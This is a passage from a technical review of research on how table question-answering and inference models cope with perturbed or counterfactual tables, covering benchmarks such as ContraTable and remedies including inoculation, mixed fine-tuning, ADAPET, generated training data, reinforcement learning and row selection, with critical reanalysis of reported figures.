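The last two rows give a rough limit on how often these models could answer without the table. Even the large models answered only 6 or 7 percent of questions this way, and some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. On questions about financial reports, they scored about 1 percent without a table. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that familiarity with Wikipedia inflates scores on WikiTableQuestions, a form of benchmark contamination. If so, the effect on these models was small.

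Memory can't easily explain a fall from 36 to 21 percent, because a model that falls back on memory has to know the true answer, and these models seldom produced it without the cell. Some of the edits may also have made the reference answer wrong. If a question asks for the lowest number in a column and an edit raises that number above another, a different row now has the lowest. The researchers checked that the answer appeared in the table, but not that the new value would still answer the question.

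With plausible false answers, the large models switched between right and wrong on 40 percent of questions, for a net loss of 14 points. They must have gone from right to wrong on about 27 percent and from wrong to right on about 13 percent. That leaves only about 8 percent that they got right both times, close to the 7 percent expected if the two sets of questions were unrelated. After a column swap, the same models were right both times on more than a quarter of questions. Changing one cell shouldn't erase the difference between easy and hard questions, so these examples may be paired incorrectly.

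The study includes one inference dataset, SciTab, but the SciTab results are of little use. The models' responses matched the correct verdict on 10 to 13 percent of claims with the original table and on none without it. Both rates are far below chance, so most responses probably weren't in the expected format.

### Attention and errors

Bhandari and colleagues also examined how a model's attention changed when they altered a table. They used entropy to measure how widely the attention weights of each token *i* are spread:

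H(i) = −Σⱼ weight(i, j) × log weight(i, j)

If a token gives equal weight to four others, the entropy is log 4, or about 1.39. If it gives 0.97 to one of them and 0.01 to each of the other three, the entropy is about 0.17.

For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on WikiTableQuestions, layout changes that altered the entropy more also lowered accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The five changes tested were swapping rows, swapping columns, transposing the table, and transposing it with either swap. The correlation was strongest in the model's middle layers and was positive for nearly all of the other small models and datasets.

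The correlation uses only five points. The reported *p*-value of 0.037 matches a standard approximation that is unreliable for so few points. Counting all 120 possible orderings gives a two-sided *p*-value of 0.083, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The search for sensitive attention heads has a similar problem, because about 43 of the model's 1,024 heads would be expected to reach a correlation of 0.90 or more by chance.

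The analysis also left out the replaced answers, so it doesn't show whether a model attends less to a cell that contradicts what it learned in training. It covers how a model responds to a new layout, and even there the scattered attention could accompany the errors without causing them.

### ContraTable

Wang and Liu designed ContraTable, a question-answering benchmark from June 2026, to test newer models on this conflict. It is based on a database of football players, clubs, countries and transfers. They kept one true copy of the database and made a false one by changing facts that a model has likely learned, such as the capitals of countries, the stadiums of clubs, and the citizenship and height of players.

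The false database has to be internally consistent. Wang and Liu shifted names and places along a chain, so that each capital, for example, went to exactly one other country. They changed linked fields, such as a country's name and code, together, and altered dates and heights only slightly. They left the records of transfers and matches unchanged.

The 214 question templates have three levels:

| Level | Number | What the model has to do |
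|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | find one row in one table and read a value |
| 2 | 79 | follow a link between tables, such as from a player to a country, then read a value |
| 3 | 74 | work out which rows matter, for example by finding the last transfer before a date, then compare, count or read |

A program computed the correct answers from each database. The prompt told the models to use only the tables provided and to give a short answer with a brief explanation. The next table shows accuracy, rounded to whole percentages, for seven of the ten models, first on the true database and then on the false one.

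| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 98 → 100 | 95 → 89 | 95 → 89 | 96 → 92 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 100 → 100 | 95 → 85 | 77 → 58 | 90 → 80 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98 → 97 | 90 → 70 | 66 → 55 | 84 → 72 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 97 → 98 | 92 → 72 | 59 → 45 | 82 → 70 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 92 → 87 | 75 → 43 | 46 → 34 | 70 → 52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 89 → 69 | 78 → 35 | 41 → 31 | 68 → 43 |
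| Qwen3.5-2B | 80 → 66 | 63 → 34 | 43 → 35 | 61 → 43 |

The best models reliably copied a false fact from a single table. GPT-5.4-Mini answered every Level 1 question correctly in both databases, but its Level 3 accuracy fell from 77.03 to 58.11 percent, or from 57 to 43 correct answers out of 74. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's overall accuracy fell only from 95.79 to 92.06 percent, a loss of 8 questions out of 214, which could be chance.

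The gap widened at both steps for only one of the ten models, GPT-5.4-Mini, although Wang and Liu conclude that it widens as the reasoning gets harder. For six others, including Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, the gap was largest at Level 2. Wang and Liu note that low scores on the true database leave less room for a drop at Level 3. Memory may also interfere less at Level 3, where many questions depend on transfer records. These records are the same in both databases, and a model is less likely to have memorised them than a country's capital.

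### How much of the gap is memory?

ContraTable doesn't test the models without tables, so it doesn't show which of the true facts each model knew. Wang and Liu read some of the explanations and found many that appealed to real-world knowledge, but they didn't count how often a wrong answer matched the true database. They plan to add both checks. A wrong answer that gives the real capital would be good evidence that the model relied on memory, but an error in counting transfers would not.

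The results of a test without tables would still need careful interpretation, because a model may know a fact but not use it when given other text. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that, in earlier research on six models, an unrelated passage made them drop a known answer in more than 60 percent of cases.

The two sets of questions also aren't perfectly matched. Each pair shares a template, but a program filled in the names separately for each database, so the two versions may ask about different players or clubs. Some of the gap could therefore come from one set having harder examples.

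The grading might also add to the gap. GPT-4o judged each answer together with its explanation. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) found that GPT-4o sometimes marks an answer wrong because it is false in the real world, even when it correctly follows the given text. In one case, GPT-4o rejected an accurate summary of a passage recommending sandpaper and motor oil for toothache as harmful advice. This bias would lower scores only on the false database. But GPT-4o accepted all 61 false-database answers from both Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-Mini at Level 1, so the bias can't have been strong on simple questions.

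Finally, the prompt didn't ask the models to reason step by step. They answered first and explained briefly afterwards, which makes it harder to answer questions that involve several tables and dates. This would lower accuracy on both databases, and it may make a model rely more on whatever answer comes most readily.

The effect would also look different in inference than in question answering. A model that recalls the real capital will answer a ContraTable question wrong when the table gives a false capital. The same model could still judge a sentence correctly, because a claim can be false both in the table and in the world.

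### Copying a fact and reasoning with it

Research on ordinary text suggests that the best models may have done so well at Level 1 because they followed the table rather than their memory. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), a survey, cites some studies in which models rely too much on memory and others in which they follow the text they are given. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, four of five models followed a single false source in 94 to 100 percent of cases.

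Sun and colleagues suggest that the effect of contradicting a model's beliefs depends on the task. They established each model's beliefs by asking the same question in several ways, then wrote passages that contradicted them. Every model could easily copy a sentence from such a passage, but accuracy fell when a question required interpretation, even though the instructions were to use only the passage. GPT-5.2 lost about 31 points when the passage contradicted its beliefs in an implausible way, for example by attributing the grooves on a moon of Mars to a dance party.

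Some tasks require a model to accept a false premise and combine it with true knowledge. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) told models to assume, for instance, that heavy rain makes deserts expand, then asked whether heavy rain helps cacti grow. GPT-4o and GPT-5 with extended reasoning scored close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The prompt for direct answers also invited models to extrapolate beyond the given context, so it was not entirely clear how far they should set their own knowledge aside.

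Tabular inference also requires a model to use some of its knowledge while setting aside whatever the table contradicts. The model can't simply ignore everything it has learned, because it needs general knowledge to interpret even a false table.

*MemoReason* (2026) compares questions about factual material with counterparts about fictitious material. More reasoning raises accuracy on both but does not necessarily close the gap between them. OLMo-3-7B-Think, which was trained to reason step by step, beat the version without that training by 15.00 points on the factual questions and 12.62 on the fictitious ones. For GPT-OSS-20B, the gap between factual and fictitious questions was 3.10 points at low reasoning effort and 4.36 at high effort, a difference too small to show that extra effort widened the gap.

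## Training models to withstand perturbation

If a model fails on perturbed examples, an obvious remedy is to train it on some. Whether this works depends on why the model failed. Its training data may not have included such examples, in which case adding a few hundred could be enough, or it may be unable to do the reasoning they require.

### Inoculation

Inoculation is a way to tell these cases apart. The tester takes a model that has already learned the task, trains it further on a small number of perturbed examples, and tests it again on both the challenge set and the original test set. Liu, Schwartz and Smith, who introduced the method in 2019, distinguished three outcomes:

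| Outcome | Challenge set | Original test set | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | improves, closing the gap | stays about the same | the first training data lacked variety |
| 2 | stays the same | stays the same | the model can't adapt to this kind of example |
| 3 | improves | gets worse | the new examples conflict with what the model had learned |

In 2021, Gupta and colleagues inoculated RoBERTa-large with 100, 200 or 300 examples. One experiment used edited hypotheses and the other used counterfactual tables. The accuracies before and after training on 300 examples, in percent, were:

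| Test set | Trained on edited hypotheses | Trained on counterfactual tables |
|---|---|---|
| alpha-1 | 74.88 → 67.24 | 74.88 → 67.34 |
| alpha-2 | 65.55 → 61.84 | 65.55 → 62.23 |
| alpha-3 | 64.94 → 58.62 | 64.94 → 57.58 |
| Originals of the perturbed alpha-1 examples | 68.94 → 68.36 | 71.99 → 65.59 |
| Label-preserving perturbations | 69.56 → 66.29 | 69.65 → 74.23 |
| Label-flipping perturbations | 51.48 → 57.49 | 44.01 → 52.09 |

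Gupta and colleagues classify both experiments as the third outcome. The model gained 6 to 8 points on the label-flipping examples and lost more than 7 points on alpha-1. They suspect the model had been relying on patterns in the original data that don't hold in the challenge sets.

For the edited hypotheses, a simpler explanation for most of the loss is that the model learned to predict "neutral" less often. The edits left out neutral hypotheses, so the extra training probably contained none. The last three rows also exclude neutral hypotheses, and accuracy on the originals there hardly changed. If these originals are typical of the entailed and contradicted hypotheses in alpha-1, accuracy on the neutral ones must have fallen from about 87 to 65 percent. Mixing some ordinary examples into the extra training might have prevented this.

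Training on the counterfactual tables also lowered the model's accuracy on the original entailed and contradicted hypotheses by 6.40 points, while raising it by 8.08 points on the flipped examples. Each flipped example has the opposite correct label from its original, so a model that ignored the table could produce most of both changes by switching some of its guesses. The results are therefore weak evidence that the model learned to use the table.

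The gains from training on edited hypotheses also transferred poorly to new tables. On label-flipping edits of sentences from the training set, the model's accuracy rose from 53.92 to 78.74 percent, four times the gain on alpha-1. Increasing the number of edited hypotheses from 100 to 300 did not help either, as alpha-1 accuracy was 57.91 percent with 100 and slightly lower with 300.

### Transfer between kinds of edit

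A model in use will encounter many kinds of perturbation, so it matters whether training on one kind helps with the others. In their 2023 multi-set study, Gupta and colleagues trained five copies of RoBERTa-large, each on 500 examples of a different kind of perturbation, then tested every copy on all five kinds. Each copy received the eight table rows most similar to the hypothesis. The figures are percentages.

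| Further training | alpha-1 | Misspellings | Negation | Numbers | Locations | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.72 | 57.30 | 46.90 | 67.20 | 70.20 | 67.10 |
| Misspellings | 75.28 | 59.20 | 43.70 | 64.30 | 66.00 | 68.30 |
| Negation | 66.94 | 52.80 | 71.90 | 69.60 | 69.70 | 62.40 |
| Numbers | 62.06 | 47.30 | 49.60 | 85.40 | 83.00 | 57.60 |
| Locations | 55.78 | 47.40 | 53.90 | 84.60 | 86.10 | 53.50 |
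| Paraphrases | 73.56 | 58.30 | 40.80 | 70.30 | 67.80 | 66.80 |

Training on negation, number or location edits greatly improved accuracy on the matching test set, but each lowered accuracy on alpha-1. Training on misspellings or paraphrases, which never change the verdict, helped less. Training on misspellings improved accuracy on them by only 1.9 points, and training on paraphrases didn't improve accuracy on paraphrases. The paraphrase result is close to the second outcome of inoculation.

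### What the model learns from edited numbers

Training on examples with edited numbers improved performance on examples with edited locations nearly as much as training on edited locations did, and the reverse was also true. Since neither set contains entailed hypotheses, a model can improve on both by predicting entailment less often.

Suppose a model never answers "entailed" and correctly labels a share *s* of the hypotheses that are not entailed. It will score roughly *s* on the number and location sets, but only about 2*s*/3 on alpha-1, where a third of the hypotheses are entailed.

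| Further training | Average on the number and location sets | Predicted alpha-1 score | Actual alpha-1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 85.4 | 56.9 | 55.8 |
| Numbers | 84.2 | 56.1 | 62.1 |

The model trained on locations scored close to the prediction, so it had probably almost stopped answering "entailed". The model trained on numbers scored six points above the prediction, so it must still have recognised some entailed hypotheses.

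A further experiment suggests that avoiding the "entailed" verdict does not fully explain the models' scores. When Gupta and colleagues trained a model on 500 number edits and 500 misspellings, it scored 84.1 percent on the number set and 70.9 percent on alpha-1. It couldn't have passed 67 percent on alpha-1 without correctly answering "entailed" many times. The misspelled examples include all three verdicts, which may have kept the model from dropping one.

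This model may have learned to compare numbers with the table, but it may also have learned to recognise edited sentences. The program that made the edits chose numbers at random, and some are absurd, such as an album released on 29 March 346. A model can label that sentence false without using the table. Training a hypothesis-only model on the same edits would show how much of the gain doesn't depend on the table. Testing on number edits that make a false sentence true would also help, because a model that labels sentences false when they look edited or contain odd numbers would get these wrong. The study includes neither test. However, the model trained on numbers and misspellings also gained 7.5 points on the location set without seeing any location edits, which better arithmetic can't explain.

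### Training on several kinds of edit

Keeping a separate model for each kind of edit is impractical, so Gupta and colleagues tried three ways of training a single model on all five:

- **Sequential training** uses 500 examples of one kind, then 500 of the next, until the model has seen all five.
- **Mixed training** combines equal numbers of each kind and presents them in one set.
- **Weighted mixed training** includes more examples of the kinds the model finds hardest. Each share is based on the inverse of the model's starting accuracy, so negation makes up 28 percent of the examples and locations 16 percent.

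The last column of the next table gives the average change in points across the five challenge sets. All other figures are percentages.

| Training | alpha-1 | Misspellings | Negation | Numbers | Locations | Paraphrases | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.72 | 57.30 | 46.90 | 67.20 | 70.20 | 67.10 | |
| Sequential, numbers last | 61.67 | 48.80 | 54.60 | 85.40 | 85.40 | 56.60 | +4.42 |
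| Sequential, locations last | 55.00 | 46.80 | 50.90 | 84.50 | 85.90 | 51.30 | +2.14 |
| Sequential, misspellings last | 74.67 | 58.90 | 57.30 | 56.10 | 65.30 | 68.00 | −0.62 |
| Sequential, paraphrases last | 73.44 | 56.50 | 45.10 | 60.00 | 71.60 | 65.80 | −1.94 |
| Mixed, 2,500 examples | 72.62 | 56.98 | 66.06 | 82.02 | 80.52 | 65.64 | +8.50 |
| Weighted, 1,500 examples | 72.07 | 56.50 | 65.42 | 80.84 | 79.54 | 65.64 | +7.85 |

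In sequential training, the last training set largely determines the result. The model that finished with locations scored 55.00 percent on alpha-1, compared with 55.78 for the model trained on locations alone. The model that began with numbers and ended with misspellings scored 11 points lower on numbers than it had before any of this training. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned earlier.

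Mixed training avoided most of the accuracy loss and left accuracy on alpha-1 almost unchanged. It gave the best result in the study, although accuracy on alpha-3 still fell from 62.33 to 59.20 percent. Weighting made little difference. With 1,500 examples in total, the average gain was 7.85 points with weights and 7.02 without, and with 500 the unweighted mixture did slightly better.

Accuracy rose by 10 to 19 points on negation, numbers and locations but fell slightly on misspellings and paraphrases, even though the model had trained on 500 examples of each. Accuracy therefore improved only on edits that can change the verdict, and on at least two of those three sets a model can also improve by changing how often it gives each verdict.

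Gupta and colleagues tested the model on an unfamiliar edit by swapping words in about 100 hypotheses, as in "Josh Groban was inside born of the U.S." The model scored 79 percent on this set before any further training and between 71.6 and 74.6 percent after mixed training. They conclude that mixed training with more examples made the model more robust to such edits. These scores don't support that conclusion, though the set is too small to establish that the training made the model worse.

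They also fine-tuned three generative language models on 300 examples, 50 of them unedited. GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B improved on the edited hypotheses. Flan-T5-Large, whose earlier training had included inference tasks, did not.

### Pattern-exploiting training

Shankarampeta and colleagues changed the form of the training task instead of adding perturbed examples. RoBERTa learns during pre-training to fill in hidden words. The usual classifier on top, by contrast, has to learn from nothing what its three outputs mean. Pattern-exploiting training turns inference back into filling a blank, also known as a cloze task. For the album table and H1, the input would look like this:

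"The Length of Breakfast in America is 46:06. [other rows]? ____, Breakfast in America is a pop album with a length of 46 minutes."

The model should fill the blank with "Yes" for an entailed hypothesis, "Maybe" for a neutral one and "No" for a contradicted one. ADAPET, the version that Shankarampeta and colleagues used, calculates the probabilities of these three words over the model's entire vocabulary. Training raises the probability of the right word and lowers those of the two wrong ones.

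ADAPET also trains the model with label-conditioned masking, which provides the label and hides a random word elsewhere in the input. If the label is "entailed", the model has to restore the word. For example, given the table, the label and "a length of ____ minutes", it should answer "46". If the label is "contradicted" or "neutral", training lowers the probability of the original word. H2 wrongly places the release at the end of 1979, so this makes sense when the hidden word is "end". But when the hidden word is "1979", training steers the model away from a correct year, so some of the training signal is noise.

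ADAPET preserved the model's ability to fill in blanks. Shankarampeta and colleagues gave each model four table rows and an entailed hypothesis with a name or number hidden. The original RoBERTa-large filled in 59.4 percent of these correctly on its first guess. Accuracy fell to 29 percent after ordinary training as a classifier, but was 59.7 percent after ADAPET. ADAPET's result is unsurprising, because its label-conditioned masking trains the same skill.

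The gains in inference were smaller. With four rows as input, ADAPET improved accuracy by 1.72 points on alpha-1, 2.11 on alpha-2 and 2.55 on alpha-3. The next table gives accuracies, in percent, on the perturbed sets with eight rows as input. The model in the last column had also trained on several large collections of sentence pairs.

| Set | Ordinary classifier | ADAPET | ADAPET with sentence-pair training |
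|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed alpha-1 | 76.56 | 78.1 | 80.2 |
| Paraphrase | 70.56 | 72.3 | 73.8 |
| Location | 67.60 | 70.0 | 67.7 |
| Misspellings | 63.05 | 62.8 | 65.9 |
| Number | 56.10 | 57.8 | 57.8 |
| Negation | 53.70 | 58.1 | 64.8 |
| Name | 32.70 | 24.7 | 31.1 |
| Number and paraphrase | 27.46 | 59.5 | 58.4 |

Most of the gains on perturbed sets are about as large as the gain on unperturbed hypotheses, which suggests a somewhat better model rather than one less sensitive to perturbation. The exception is negation, where ADAPET alone adds 4.4 points. The 11-point gain in the last column may come largely from the sentence pairs, but no ordinary classifier with the same extra training is available for comparison.

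The doubled accuracy in the last row, which Shankarampeta and colleagues highlight, reflects an unstable baseline more than the method's effect. The classifier's 27.46 percent is the unreliable score from the earlier comparison of table lengths. With the whole table as input, ADAPET led by only about 5 points. On a sample of 100 examples whose labels a person had corrected, both scored 52 percent with four rows.

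### Tables and hypotheses made by program

Human-made examples are expensive, which is one reason the inoculation experiments used so few, but a program can generate many more. *Understanding tables with intermediate pre-training* (2020) reports an early success with this approach. Training TAPAS on synthetic and counterfactual statements substantially improved its accuracy on TabFact, even when the model was then trained on only part of TabFact's training data.

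Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Realistic Data Augmentation Framework for Enhancing Tabular Reasoning*, generated both the hypotheses and the tables. Because infoboxes about the same kind of thing share many keys, a person could write a template once, such as "[person] died before [year]", and a program filled it from every suitable table. To make a false sentence, the program kept the template and inserted a value from another table, so that true and false sentences would have nearly the same wording.

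The program also made five counterfactual versions of each table by replacing, adding or deleting values. Hand-written rules, such as one requiring birth to precede death, kept each table consistent. In one example, the infobox for the actress Janet Leigh gives her birth as July 1927 and her death as October 2004, which entails that she lived past 70. In the altered table, she dies in January 1994, at 66, which contradicts that statement.

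The program used 660 templates and 10,182 tables to produce Auto-TNLI, a dataset of 1,478,662 pairs. A human judge agreed with the label in 99.4 percent of about 1,300 cases. The matched wording reduced the clues in the hypotheses but didn't remove them. A model given only the hypotheses scored between 54 and 67 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, depending on how the researchers divided the data.

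The templates can't produce neutral hypotheses, so Kumar and colleagues split the task in two. One RoBERTa-base model decided whether a hypothesis was neutral, and a second chose between "entailed" and "contradicted". They trained the second model on the generated data, then on some or all of the human-written InfoTabS examples. Its accuracies, in percent, were:

| Share of human data | alpha-1, without → with generated data | alpha-2 | alpha-3 |
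|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 65.75 → 68.89 | 43.81 → 53.53 | 57.72 → 63.50 |
| 15% | 69.14 → 70.83 | 47.31 → 53.03 | 64.42 → 68.47 |
| 25% | 69.75 → 73.75 | 49.79 → 55.25 | 64.08 → 67.42 |
| 100% | 73.58 → 76.33 | 56.92 → 56.92 | 70.58 → 72.00 |

The alpha-2 column is the most relevant to robustness because its verdicts are reversed. With 5 percent of the human data, the model scored below the 50 percent expected from guessing, probably because it had learned wording clues that pointed to the wrong verdict. Adding the generated data removed most of that harm but left the model only a few points above chance. With all the human data, adding the generated data did not improve the alpha-2 score.

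Training on MultiNLI as well gave the best results. With all the human data, the two-stage system reached 72.00 percent on alpha-1 and 62.50 on alpha-2, up from 68.94 and 60.56 without the generated data. But that comparison added both MultiNLI and Auto-TNLI to the second model's training data, so the generated tables may account for only part of the improvement.

A system called Tenet doesn't need templates for particular kinds of table. Bussotti, Veltri and colleagues (2023), in *Generation of Training Examples for Tabular Natural Language Inference*, explain its three steps with a table of four people, in which Mike is 47, Anne is 22, John is 19 and Paul is 18:

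1. **Choose the evidence.** Without human examples, Tenet picks cells at random. If a person has already marked the names and ages of Mike and Anne as evidence for a sentence, Tenet instead constructs a database query that returns those four cells. The same query also finds every other pair in which the first person is older, such as Anne and John.
2. **Write a true sentence.** Tenet works out different ways to describe the cells, such as by comparing, filtering or counting them. It then asks a language model to write a sentence of that kind, for example "Mike is older than Anne".
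3. **Write a false sentence.** Tenet damages a copy of the table by shuffling values, adding or removing a row and inserting numbers outside the original range. A sentence that is true of the damaged copy should be false of the original.

The third step can mislabel examples. If the copy lists Anne's age as 47 and Paul's as 19, it supports the sentence "Anne is older than Paul", which is also true of the original table. The unusual values may also create a shortcut, because a model could learn to reject any sentence containing a value that isn't in the table.

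In *A Framework for the Generation of Training Examples from Tabular Data*, Bussotti, Papotti and colleagues (2024) tested Tenet, a system that generates training examples from tables. They used the FEVEROUS dataset and a RoBERTa-large model already trained on several inference datasets. With fewer than 150 tables, training on Tenet's examples gave accuracy more than 20 points higher than training on human-written ones. Accuracy with Tenet's examples passed 80 percent at 200 tables and stayed ahead up to about 700 tables. When they combined both sources, the generated examples helped most where human-written ones were scarce.

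Part of this advantage comes from quantity. Tenet generated six examples per table, while human annotators wrote one, so with 150 tables the model trained on either 900 generated examples or 150 human ones. This comparison is fair for someone who has tables but no annotators, but it doesn't show that a generated example is as useful for training as a human one. The test used ordinary FEVEROUS claims, so it measured accuracy but not the effect of perturbation.

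### Reinforcement learning

More recent work suggests that a model can become more robust without training on perturbed tables. In *Reasoning-Table*, Lei, Meng and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model, on seven datasets of questions about tables.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce a given response. One version trained the model on only the correct answers. Another trained it on step-by-step reasoning generated by stronger models, after the researchers discarded responses that reached a wrong answer or repeated themselves.

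In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reasoning and learns from the result. Lei and colleagues used GRPO, sampling 16 responses to each question. A response earns 1 for a correct answer and another 0.2 for following the required format. GRPO compares each reward with the group average, then makes the better responses more likely and the worse ones less likely. If 4 of 16 well-formatted responses are correct, the average reward is 0.45, so the correct ones are 0.75 above it and the others 0.25 below. If all 16 receive the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

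Lei and colleagues then randomly reordered the rows and columns. The accuracies below, in percent, are for WikiTableQuestions, which tests question answering rather than inference.

| Training | Original | Columns reordered | Rows reordered | Both | Loss with both (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.27 | 56.80 | 51.56 | 47.26 | 10.01 |
| Supervised, answers only | 57.21 | 53.61 | 48.82 | 46.38 | 10.83 |
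| Supervised, with reasoning | 72.35 | 68.46 | 64.70 | 57.66 | 14.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 72.75 | 70.31 | 68.58 | 66.80 | 5.95 |
| Supervised with reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 75.46 | 74.50 | 70.80 | 68.20 | 7.26 |

In their text, Lei and colleagues report a 15.22 percent loss in accuracy after supervised fine-tuning, but this figure matches neither supervised model in their results. The listed accuracies still support their main point. The model trained on written reasoning and the one trained by reinforcement learning were almost equally accurate on the original tables, but the reinforcement learning model was more than 9 points more accurate after reordering.

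Some of each loss may be legitimate, because Lei and colleagues don't report removing the few questions whose answers depend on the order of the table. This could help explain why reordering rows caused larger losses here than reordering columns, but it affects all five models and can't account for the differences between them.

Changing the table format produced a similar pattern. Lei and colleagues had trained the models on Markdown tables from WikiTableQuestions. When the same tables were converted to comma-separated text, accuracy fell from 74.88 to 69.44 percent after supervised training with reasoning, but stayed at 76.35 percent after reinforcement learning. With a third format, the printed form of a table in a Python program, accuracy fell by about 4 points for both models.

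Lei and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that a supervised model copies another model's reasoning, while reinforcement learning lets it find reasoning that works. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause. The two methods also used different selections of questions, because supervised training needed a usable piece of written reasoning for each one. More importantly, the experiment didn't include a supervised model trained on shuffled tables. In the TableFormer experiments, adding one shuffled copy of each training table removed TAPAS's average loss, so this method, which takes less computation than reinforcement learning, might have removed much of the difference.

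It is also unknown whether the benefit extends to inference, because Lei and colleagues trained models on TabFact and FEVEROUS but tested them only on unaltered tables. On TabFact, reinforcement learning scored 91.46 percent and supervised training with reasoning scored 90.18 percent. On FEVEROUS, supervised training on the verdicts alone scored 86.84 percent and reinforcement learning scored 86.53 percent.

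## Evidence selection, prompting and reasoning steps as remedies

Besides training a model on edited examples, researchers can change which parts of the table it reads or how it reaches a verdict. These changes often raise accuracy on ordinary tests, but few studies have also edited the tables or hypotheses to test whether the verdicts become more stable.

### Selecting rows before judging

RoBERTa-large often reached the right verdict without using the relevant rows. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tried to prevent this in *Right for the Right Reason* by splitting inference into two stages. One model selects the relevant rows, and a second judges the hypothesis from those rows alone. One of their hypotheses about the album table is that Supertramp produced an album less than an hour long. For this hypothesis, the first model should pass on only the Producer and Length rows, leaving out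 others such as Genre and Label.

Some of their selection methods need no labelled rows and instead turn each row and the hypothesis into vectors, then rank the rows by their similarity to the hypothesis. An earlier method always kept the four most similar rows, although 54 percent of hypotheses need only one row and 38 percent need two. The improved version keeps at most two rows, drops any row below a similarity threshold, and raises a row's score when its words exactly match words in the hypothesis. Another version gets its vectors from SimCSE, a model trained to give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors.

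The supervised method is a RoBERTa-large classifier that takes one row and the hypothesis and predicts whether the row is relevant. The researchers trained it on rows marked by crowdworkers. Because tables contain about six irrelevant rows for every relevant one, they used only three per relevant row, choosing the irrelevant rows most similar to the hypothesis.

The next table compares the selected rows with human labels, using F1 scores that penalise both missed and surplus rows.

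| Selection method | alpha-1 | alpha-2 | alpha-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four most similar rows | 33.36 | 35.72 | 33.38 |
| At most two rows, with word-match bonus | 71.49 | 73.28 | 63.41 |
| At most two rows, with SimCSE | 75.79 | 75.74 | 68.81 |
| Trained classifier | 84.49 | 86.58 | 72.61 |
| Human annotators | 88.62 | 89.23 | 88.56 |

Returning fewer rows explains part of the increase from 33 to 71, because a method that always keeps four rows can't score much above 55, even if it never misses a relevant row.

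The second model was also RoBERTa-large. Its accuracy, in percent, depended on which rows it received:

| Rows given to the second model | alpha-1 | alpha-2 | alpha-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole table | 74.88 | 65.55 | 64.94 |
| Four most similar rows | 75.78 | 67.22 | 64.88 |
| At most two rows, with word-match bonus | 74.66 | 67.38 | 65.83 |
| Rows chosen by the trained classifier | 77.34 | 71.15 | 68.92 |
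| Rows marked by people | 78.83 | 71.61 | 71.55 |

The whole-table model used the original template sentences, while the models with four rows or fewer used better-written ones, so their results may differ for reasons other than row selection. The four-row method is therefore the fairest baseline, and the classifier scored 1.56, 3.93 and 4.04 points higher than it.

The alpha-2 result, with its reversed verdicts, is this study's closest thing to a test of robustness. The gap between alpha-1 and alpha-2 shrank from 9.3 points with the whole table to 6.2 with the classifier's rows. But it was still 7.2 points when people picked the rows, and people show almost no gap when they judge the hypotheses themselves. Reading the wrong rows was therefore only part of the problem, and a model with exactly the right evidence can still rely on the wording of the hypothesis.

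### When the selection misses a row

The classifier missed 312 relevant rows on alpha-1, 286 on alpha-2 and 508 on alpha-3. At about 1.5 relevant rows per hypothesis, it missed roughly one in nine relevant rows on alpha-1 and nearly one in five on alpha-3. It also selected 430, 358 and 1,053 irrelevant rows, respectively.

An extra row adds clutter but does not remove any evidence, whereas the second model cannot recover a row that the classifier missed. If the classifier drops the Length row in the Supertramp example, only the Producer row remains. The correct label given that row alone is neutral, although the full table entails the hypothesis. A second model that reasons correctly from the Producer row will therefore be marked wrong, while one that guesses from the wording may be marked right.

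Because the classifier processes each row separately, deleting or inserting a row it wouldn't select can't change the second model's input or verdict. Reordering should also matter less, since two selected rows can appear in only two orders.

There is no such guarantee when a relevant row is deleted. The second model still receives the hypothesis and might predict the same label as before, as the whole-table model did in most cases. Gupta and colleagues didn't repeat the deletion test with the two-stage system, so we don't know whether that system would answer "neutral" more often.

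Selection can also remove too much from larger tables. In *What to Keep and What to Drop*, Jang (2025) used a language model and text-similarity scores to filter columns and rows before passing the table to older models such as TAPAS. The filter removed about 70 percent of the cells. Accuracy improved on question-answering datasets the models had not been trained on, but fell slightly on table fact verification. Checking a claim that most incumbents won re-election requires every row, while a question can often be answered from a few cells.

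### Prompts that warn about edits

The multi-set study of 2023, whose fine-tuning experiments used RoBERTa-large, also tested whether prompts could protect larger models that were costly to retrain. Gupta and colleagues sampled 300 edited InfoTabS hypotheses for each of five kinds of edit and compared them with the same hypotheses before editing. With only a description of the task, the average accuracies, in percent, were:

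| Model | Original hypotheses | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL | 73.98 | 66.06 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.45 | 57.59 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 62.84 | 53.30 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 54.07 | 45.20 |
| Flan-T5-small | 46.76 | 48.06 |

Flan-T5-small, the weakest model, appears to be the most robust. Its accuracy rose from 59.6 to 71.0 percent when locations changed and from 39.3 to 49.3 percent when numbers changed. Those are the two sets without entailed hypotheses, so a model that seldom answers "entailed" has an advantage on them.

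The researchers then added worked examples, each with written reasoning that leads to the verdict. This technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, encourages a model to write out its own reasoning before it answers. One prompt used six examples with unedited hypotheses. Two others covered all five kinds of edit, one with long descriptions and fewer examples, the other with short descriptions and more examples. The figures for edited hypotheses are averages over the five sets.

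| Prompt | GPT-3.5, original | GPT-3.5, edited | LLaMA-2-13B, original | LLaMA-2-13B, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 69.45 | 57.59 | 54.07 | 45.20 |
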